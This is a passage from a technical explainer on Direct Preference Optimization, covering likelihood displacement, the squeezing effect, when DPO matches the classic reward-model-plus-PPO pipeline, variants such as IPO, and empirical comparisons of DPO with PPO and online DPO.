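With $\lambda$ set to 5, the policy with log ratios of 2 and −3 still has a loss of 0.47, because its chosen answer has become more likely. The loss of the policy with log ratios of −5 and −15 rises from 0.31 to 1.70, so DPO-Positive reverses DPO's ranking of the two policies.

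*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the classic objective with other measures of distance between distributions and works out which of them give a loss that resists displacement.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, some other answer must become more likely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) attribute much of the lost probability to what they call the squeezing effect.

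The effect comes from how a language model computes probabilities. The model outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum. When an update pushes down one token's log-probability, that token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gains the most.

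Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and one large update, with a step size of 1, pushes down the last token. The new probabilities are 0.89, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The two middle tokens lose nearly half their probability, even though the update was not aimed at them, and the top token gains all of it. If the chosen answer uses one of the middle tokens, pushing down the rejected answer also makes the chosen answer less likely.

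Training also raises the probability of the chosen answer, which counteracts this, but only at that answer's own tokens. After the two answers diverge, training lowers the probability of the rejected answer's tokens in contexts where there is no chosen token to raise. Because the network uses the same weights in every context, this can also affect the chosen answer's probability.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers and of several other texts, including paraphrases of both. All of these became less likely during DPO. The chosen answer fell more slowly than its paraphrases, and the rejected answer fell faster than its own, as the two pushes would suggest. Probability rose for the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. The total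 log-probability of these tokens went from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a faster rise than SFT had produced for the chosen answers, from −130 to −90. A model this concentrated on its most likely tokens is more likely to repeat phrases.

Squeezing is strongest when the rejected answer was already very unlikely, which is common when another model wrote it. Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answers then start from a higher probability, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the model trained this way was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

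Later work has found the same pattern. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, answers with very low probabilities lost a disproportionate amount of probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to the reinforcement learning method GRPO and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

### When the two answers are too similar

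Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could build. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After SFT, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before DPO and at its largest drop.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
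|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", "Yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

In the top row, the probability mostly moved to other spellings of the same word, which was harmless. But training a model to answer No instead of Never made it more likely to answer Yes. Earlier work attributed the effect to long answers, large datasets or the SFT stage, but these cannot fully explain it, because the experiments used a single prompt and one-token answers, and the effect also appeared in models that had skipped SFT.

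In Razin and colleagues' explanation, the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries). When each answer is a single token, the DPO update moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two tokens' vectors have in common cancels out.

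In a made-up example, let the vectors be (−1, 1) for No, (−2, 0) for Never and (1, 1) for Yes, where the first number represents how strongly the word expresses agreement. No minus Never is (1, 1). Moving the hidden vector one step in that direction changes the logit of No by 0, of Never by −2 and of Yes by +2. If No starts with a probability of 0.85, Never with 0.10 and Yes with 0.05, then after two steps No is at 0.24 and Yes is at 0.76. The gap between the logits of No and Never has widened, which lowers the loss. Real vectors have thousands of entries, and training also changes the tokens' vectors, but the cancellation works in the same way.

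For longer answers, the hidden vectors also matter. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that takes them into account, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the chosen answer's tokens, $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. To test the score, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, with scores that differed between groups. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which the DPO-Positive paper had suggested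 as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

### The refusal experiment

To test whether displacement can cause harm, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. If only one answer was a refusal, it was labeled as preferred; otherwise a reward model chose between them.

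The models became less safe. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, since the training rewarded only refusals.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Most pairs therefore trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and probability moved from refusals to answers that complied. The models had written both answers themselves, so the failure occurred even with on-policy data, which should reduce squeezing.

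When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Discarding 85% of a dataset is expensive if people labelled it, and some later work argues against it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and organises training by difficulty. On UltraFeedback, with Llama-3-8B, this method did better than both DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them only as comparison signals, without applying the DPO loss to them directly. The best choice may depend on the data,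 because a model can learn little from two near-identical refusals, but two similar answers to a hard question may differ in a crucial step.

### When a falling probability is harmless

The best possible policy sometimes lowers the probability of the chosen answer. In the toy case from the earlier sections, B beats C in 73% of comparisons, so B is usually the chosen answer in that pair. But the best policy at a beta of 0.5 lowers B's probability from 0.5 to 0.25, because A is better than both.

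A preference label shows which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that the model should imitate both answers if both are good and forget both if both are poor. They add ratings of how much better the chosen answer is, and their methods beat DPO on average across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But a small difference in rating still doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

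Some of the fall follows from arithmetic. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument that Rafailov and other co-authors made in 2024. The log ratio, averaged over answers drawn from the reference model, equals minus a KL divergence, so the average can't be above zero. For the best policy in the toy case at a beta of 1, it is −0.24. If the reference model came from SFT on the chosen answers, those answers resemble its own output, so their average log ratio should fall too. Chosen answers became more likely in Razin and colleagues' groups with low CHES scores, so *MaPPO* goes too far in presenting the fall as an inevitable result of DPO training.

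The fall in probability may also be uneven within an answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens, and suggests that this partly explains why DPO can improve a model's writing despite displacement. Razin and colleagues take DPO's good record in general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often harmless there.

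A drop in the probability of the chosen answers during training is a reason to sample from the model and see what has replaced them. If the samples are rewordings of the chosen answers, or better answers, the drop is not a concern. In the refusal experiment, a few samples would have revealed the problem.

### How often the trained model ranks the pair correctly

Even if DPO leaves the level of the probabilities open, one might expect it to get their order right. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They call this ranking accuracy. (It compares the probabilities themselves, not the implicit rewards.)

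Most of the publicly available models that Chen and colleagues tested, whether trained with DPO or RLHF, ranked fewer than 60% of answer pairs correctly on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% correctly on one of them. This is partly because chosen answers tend to be longer and every extra token lowers an answer's probability, but adjusting for length raised the figure only to 54%. Chen and colleagues calculated that a model at the exact optimum of the DPO objective would typically rank 98% or 99% of pairs correctly.

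The shortfall arises because DPO starts from the reference model's ranking, which is often wrong. Let $c$ be the log of the ratio of the reference model's probability for the rejected answer to its probability for the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.47 if $c$ is 5, 0.13 if $c$ is 20 and 0.007 if $c$ is 50. For answers of 200 tokens, a $c$ of 20 averages only 0.1 per token, so even a mild preference for the wrong answer is hard to reverse.

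In a training run with Pythia-2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the loss on held-out pairs was lowest. The loss had fallen mainly because the gap between the two answers had widened in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Better ranking doesn't guarantee better answers either. Chen and colleagues also tracked the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a baseline's. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling then, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have trained for too long.

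## When does DPO reach the same policy as the classic pipeline?

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as a way to optimise the classic objective exactly. For DPO to reach the best policy under that objective, four premises have to hold:

- Labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The comparisons cover the answers that the model could give.
- The network can represent the best policy.
- There are enough labels to show how often people prefer one answer to another.

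None of these premises holds exactly in practice. But a false premise doesn't always lead the two methods to different policies, because some violations affect the classic pipeline as much as DPO.

### Preferences that fit no score

Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, by two votes to one each time, and no set of scores for the three answers can reproduce this cycle.

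Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far a set of preferences is from fitting any scores. Let $f(A,B)$ be the log-odds that a labeller prefers A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the difference between the two scores, so the log-odds around a triangle of answers cancel:

$$f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = 0$$

For other preferences, the sum (the "curl") can differ from zero. In the cycle above, each term is $\log 2$, so the curl is $3 \log 2 \approx 2.08$. Wills and colleagues square the curl and average it over random triples of answers. They prove that this average, the triangle curl, is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

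Preferences can fail to fit the model even when they don't form a cycle. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time, the order is consistent, but the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Under the model, A would have to beat C 88% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores predict 66% for the two neighbouring pairs and 80% for A against C, so all three predictions are wrong. A larger network can't fix this. Wills and colleagues show that, as long as no preference is too close to unanimous, a positive triangle curl keeps the loss above the lowest value a predictor without scores could reach.

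The classic pipeline has the same problem, since its reward model also compares answers by their scores. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods share an optimum even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Every reward function has a best policy, and that policy's DPO loss equals the reward function's loss on the same comparisons. Every policy is the best one for some reward function. So if a policy had a lower DPO loss than the best policy for the best-fitting reward function, its implicit reward would fit the data better than the best fit, which is impossible. In the cycle of three labellers, both methods would give A, B and C equal rewards and leave the reference model unchanged.

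### Near-unanimous labels

The proof requires the loss to reach its minimum at finite rewards, which fails when all the labels for a pair agree. A preference rate of 73% corresponds to a reward gap of 1, 99% to 4.6 and 99.9% to 6.9, and the gap grows without limit as the rate approaches 100%. The best policy shifts the log-odds between two answers by the reward gap divided by beta, so an unlimited gap drives the losing answer's probability to zero at any beta. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach unanimity.

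This can happen even when real preferences aren't unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and with only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous.

A reward model has the same difficulty in principle, because its loss also keeps falling as the gap grows, but in practice regularisation keeps its scores finite. If the gap stops at 3, the classic pipeline shifts the log-odds by 3 at a beta of 1 and by 0.3 at a beta of 10, so beta still controls how far the policy moves. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it has no separately trained reward model. But an engineer who stopped DPO when the implicit reward gap reached 3 would get the same odds between the two answers as the classic pipeline. For a single pair, then, the two methods differ in how far their training usually goes.

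Their own remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), changes the objective. It replaces the reward with the probability that a labeller prefers the answer to one drawn at random from a fixed distribution. That probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has a finite quantity to balance. In the notation of the earlier sections, the loss for one pair is

$$\Big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

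DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log ratios grows, but IPO's rises again once the gap passes $1/(2\beta)$. The table shows how far each method moves the log-odds when there are only two answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and $\beta = 1$.

| Labellers who prefer the better answer | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

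With unanimous labels, IPO gives the better answer a probability of 0.62 at a beta of 1 and 0.99 at a beta of 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in both cases.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also simulated a problem in which labellers had no preference among 1,000 possible answers, so the correct policy was the uniform reference model. In 1,000 random comparisons, some answers won every time they appeared and many lost every time, purely by chance. With a weak penalty, both DPO and IPO moved far from the uniform policy. With a stronger penalty, IPO stayed close to it, but DPO still concentrated on a few answers that had won by chance. The simulations used neither a language model nor the shared network weights that would stop a real model from fitting each pair separately.

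IPO leaves other problems unsolved. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model, so both probabilities can still fall. Chen and colleagues show that even at zero loss, IPO leaves the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one if the reference model favoured the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability. When $\beta$ is 0.1, that margin is 5, which is small for long answers.

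Experiments comparing IPO and DPO on language models have mixed results. On AlpacaEval 2, Yang and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 20.4% for IPO and 25.1% for DPO, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. IPO scored 31.7% and DPO scored 27.1%.

### Answers missing from the data

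*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong when the data don't cover every answer. The example has three possible answers and a dataset with one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
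| Policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy gives the first answer probability $a$ and the second probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

This is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. The third answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the policy can give it any share of the remaining probability. PPO can't give it any, because the reference model gives it a probability of 0 and the KL divergence would be infinite.

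Xu and colleagues use the example to prove that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't find some of the policies that do. The second claim depends on the reference model giving an answer zero probability. A language model's softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability, as Theorem 1 in the DPO paper assumes. Under that assumption, every policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for some reward function that fits the comparisons equally well. In the example, a reward model trained on the same single comparison could give the third answer any score.

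The methods can still differ in which of these policies they reach. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. At a beta of 1, the classic pipeline would make the third answer nine times as likely as the first only if the reward model scored it 6.1 points higher. At a beta of 0.1, an error of 0.61 points would be enough. The KL penalty therefore protects well against errors about unseen answers only when beta is large compared with the errors. PPO has this protection, but DPO lacks it because its loss covers only the answers in the dataset.

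Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also scored some missing answers too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. So DPO drifts towards unseen answers in practice, though far less than the 0.9 in the three-answer example.

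IPO doesn't solve the coverage problem either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers, one of which never appears in the data, where infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

### What the network can represent

Full coverage isn't enough if the network can't represent the best policy. Gopalan and colleagues show this with three answers, P, Q and R, and a policy with one parameter, $\theta$. The answers' probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively, so making P more likely makes Q less likely. The answers' true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$ and gives each answer a probability of one third.

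If nearly all the comparisons are between P and R, labellers prefer P 73% of the time, and DPO raises $\theta$ to match. This makes Q, the best answer, much less likely. At a beta of 1, the results are as follows:

| Policy | P | Q | R | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons P against R | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons P against Q | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
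| Classic pipeline with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO makes the model worse than it was before training, even with unlimited and error-free Bradley-Terry data. This is worse than likelihood displacement because the best answer becomes less likely while a worse one becomes more likely. The classic pipeline avoids this problem if its reward model is accurate, because it searches for the best policy the network can represent, regardless of which pairs the labellers compared.

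Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. These numbers can represent the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. A penalty restricts them to adjustments that wouldn't change the classic pipeline's solution, at least for policies close to the reference model. In the MMLU-Pro test above, AuxDPO reached 39.3%, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 25.4% for the untrained model. This large gain doesn't show that limited capacity held DPO back, since the extra numbers may also help in other ways.

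The classic pipeline isn't always the safer choice, because its reward model can also be too weak. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods by how well their policies score on the classic objective with the true reward. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
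|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal, and both optimal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Classic pipeline at least as good | Either can be better |

In the bottom right cell, the two methods give equal results if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's log ratios.

Shi and colleagues argue that preferences are usually harder to represent in a policy than in a reward model. A reward model scores a complete answer, but a policy has to spread that score over individual tokens, so the probability of each token must reflect the value of all the continuations that could follow it, weighted by how likely the reference model is to produce them. In small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), they weakened either the policy, by freezing half of its layers, or the reward model, by training only its last layers. The classic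 pipeline did better than DPO when the policy was weakened, and worse when the reward model was. These runs used a version of DPO that collects new pairs during training, so they test the table only indirectly.

### How many labels are enough

With limited data, the two methods can differ even when both networks are large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, where the true reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model can learn the reward with an error that shrinks roughly as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks only as $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants.

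This is again because the right probability for the first token depends on both the reward and the value of possible second tokens, and that value can involve all 1,000 features. However, the reward model's advantage comes from an estimator designed to find a few important features, which ordinary reward model training doesn't use. A test on real preference data is more persuasive. With between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer.

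More data can't remove every error, though. The finite-data bound in Wills and colleagues has separate terms for the network's limited capacity, the limited number of comparisons and the triangle curl. A larger network reduces the capacity term but can increase the term for limited comparisons. Neither a larger network nor more data changes the triangle curl.

### A reference model that favours the rejected answer

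Yang and colleagues claim that the equivalence also depends on the reference model. According to their main theorem, DPO and the classic pipeline optimise the same objective if and only if every pair in the dataset meets this condition:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In words, the reference model must not favour the rejected answer so strongly that the best policy under the classic objective favours it too. Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of pairs break this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1. The reward gap divided by beta averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47.

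The toy case from the earlier sections can test the theorem. Its reference model's log-odds of A over B are −0.92, and the reward gap is 1. At a beta of 2, the right-hand side of the condition is −0.5, so the condition fails. If the theorem were right, DPO and the classic pipeline should disagree here.

With unlimited Bradley-Terry data, A wins 73% of the comparisons and B wins 27%. Let $u$ be the amount by which the policy shifts the log-odds of A over B. The average DPO loss is then

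$$-0.73 \log \sigma(\beta u) - 0.27 \log \sigma(-\beta u)$$

The DPO loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta u) = 0.73$, which means that $\beta u = 1$ and $u = 0.5$. The new log-odds are −0.42, or about two A's for every three B's. The classic objective gives the same odds, since its best policy at $\beta = 2$ gives A a probability of 0.33 and B a probability of 0.49. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer the policy favours. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data and a network that can represent the optimum, the two methods agree whether or not the condition holds.

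Yang and colleagues partly concede this in an appendix, where they write that the step from reward to policy is valid whichever answer the optimal policy favours. In their analysis, the methods disagree because they treat each pair as if its label always favoured the same answer. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so it has no finite optimum, while they keep the reward gap in the classic pipeline finite. But unanimous labels cause the same problem for pairs that meet the condition, and a reward model trained on those labels would have no finite optimum either.

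The paper helps explain why DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 50 in log-probability and beta is 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time the two answers are equally likely under the policy being trained.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), reached 27.6%. CPO requires a larger gap between the two log ratios, by a margin that depends on the reference model's probabilities. The experiment shows that a poor reference model hurts DPO, but they compared DPO only with CPO, so it doesn't show that the classic pipeline would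 have done better.

CPO also has a different objective, which adds to the classic one a reward for favouring the chosen answer. Whether this is an improvement depends on the aim of training. The classic objective is designed so that the reference model can outweigh a weak preference. Making the model favour the chosen answer even then requires a lower beta, a better reference model or a different objective, with PPO as well as DPO.

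## How does DPO compare with reinforcement learning in practice?

In theory, either method can perform better. In experiments, DPO outperformed PPO in the first comparisons in 2023, but better-tuned versions of PPO outperformed DPO in most comparisons in 2024. Later work traced much of the remaining gap to a difference in training data. PPO trains on answers from the current version of the model, while DPO usually trains on answers collected beforehand.

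### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2 Large had to complete the beginning of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well each method optimised the classic objective.

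The experiment included 22 training runs across several methods, with different limits on how far the policy could move from the reference model. DPO's betas ranged from 0.05 to 5, for instance, and PPO's target KL divergences from 3 to 12. After every 100 steps, the policy was measured for its average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. The highest rewards at each KL divergence form a curve called the reward-KL frontier. In the toy case from the earlier sections, the best policy has a KL divergence of 0.06 and a reward of 1.15 at a beta of 2, 0.23 and 1.38 at a beta of 1, and 0.72 and 1.71 at a beta of 0.5. These three points lie on the frontier because no policy can earn more at the same KL divergence.

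DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that had extra tuning and trained on the classifier's true reward. No method could have beaten that version at the same KL divergence if it had found the best policies for its objective, so the PPO runs must have stopped short of the optimum. The experiment is good evidence that PPO is hard to run well, but it provides little evidence about how well a properly run PPO can perform.

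The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. Every method started from the same SFT model, a version of GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. SFT on the chosen summaries alone barely improved on the starting model.

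In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 judgements, the standard error is about 3 points, so DPO's lead is probably real but could be small. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its prompt asked for concise summaries, and 47% when it didn't. Changing the prompt therefore changed which method GPT-4 favoured, and a gap of 4 points between two GPT-4 win rates is weak evidence by itself.

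The same two models then summarised news articles, which were not part of their preference training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. Both models usually lost to the reference, but DPO still outperformed PPO, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

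The third task, dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same Anthropic dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. They instead compared DPO with "best of 128", which samples 128 answers from the SFT model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better, with a small fraction of the computation per answer. Rafailov and colleagues treat best of 128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, an assumption that the dialogue task doesn't test.

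### PPO with better tuning

Early in 2024, the best-known commercial assistants relied on PPO, while models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks. Xu and colleagues asked whether poor tuning explained PPO's weak academic results. The largest effects were on programming problems, where automatic tests can check whether a program works. The table shows the share of problems that the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved. On APPS, the model had five attempts per problem. On CodeContests, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of those that passed the public tests.

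| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| PPO, basic settings | 18.0% | 1.1% | – |
| PPO, tuned | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |
| DPO | – | – | 0% |
| DPO, repeated rounds | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

PPO beat DPO on APPS only after changes to its basic settings. With the basic settings, it solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. Rescaling the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

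DPO's score of zero on CodeContests came from training on pairs of correct and incorrect programs written by people. After one pass through the data, the model produced meaningless code fragments. This resembles the squeezing effect, although Xu and colleagues didn't measure it. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, neither method improved on SFT, which solved 30.0% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 29.4% for PPO and 20.9% for repeated rounds of DPO.

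The gap was narrower in dialogue. Both methods started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to be both safe and helpful. The preferred answer in each training pair was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. In their main comparison, the PPO model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and scored 1.69 for helpfulness, compared with 95.8% and −2.86 for the DPO model.

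The main comparison greatly exaggerates PPO's lead over DPO in helpfulness. Its DPO model was trained without any pairs with two safe answers, the only pairs whose labels reflected helpfulness, in order to make it safer. When those pairs were kept and only the pairs with two unsafe answers were removed, DPO scored 2.46 for helpfulness, but its safety rate fell to 80.8%. PPO from the same starting model still did better on both measures, scoring 4.47 for helpfulness with a safety rate of 99.6%.

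A broader test, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found a much smaller gap. It started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it with each method on the same five preference datasets in turn. Averaged over the datasets and 11 benchmarks, PPO was 0.7 points better, and it led on all five datasets. The difference varied by skill:

| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
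|---|---|
| Coding | 2.9 |
| Safety | 2.3 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's lead in coding appeared on every dataset, but its lead in safety came from one, a collection of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points. PPO's lead in reasoning may reflect a change in style, since models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through a problem step by step before answering.

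The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Some popular datasets made the model worse overall, and switching from a bad dataset to a good one improved the score over ten times as much as switching from DPO to PPO.

PPO offered two ways to improve the result without new human labels. Its reward model can be larger than the policy, and it can train on prompts that have no labelled answers. Ivison and colleagues found that going from a 13-billion to a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the average by only 0.6 points, but raised the score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, from 53% to 58%. When they also took the training prompts from GSM8K, the score reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Extra maths and coding prompts didn't help on general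 benchmarks.

### Training on fresh answers

These comparisons change two things at once. PPO has a different loss from DPO, and it also trains on-policy, meaning on answers sampled from the model while it is training. DPO can use such answers too:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model or an automatic check picks a better and a worse answer.
3. DPO updates the policy on the resulting pairs.
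4. After a set number of updates, the program that generates answers loads the policy's new weights, and the cycle repeats.

DPO is online if the program that generates responses reloads the model's weights after every update, and offline if it never reloads them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several settings in between in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, starting from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They trained separate models on maths problems, where a program checked the final answer, and on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scored the answers. They also ran the reinforcement learning method GRPO for comparison.

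| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Math500 is a set of 500 maths problems. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard consist of general requests, and GPT-4o was the judge for the figures shown. Online DPO gained nearly twice as much as offline DPO on maths and about four times as much on AlpacaEval 2. Online DPO's results were close to GRPO's, and each method was ahead on one of the two general benchmarks.

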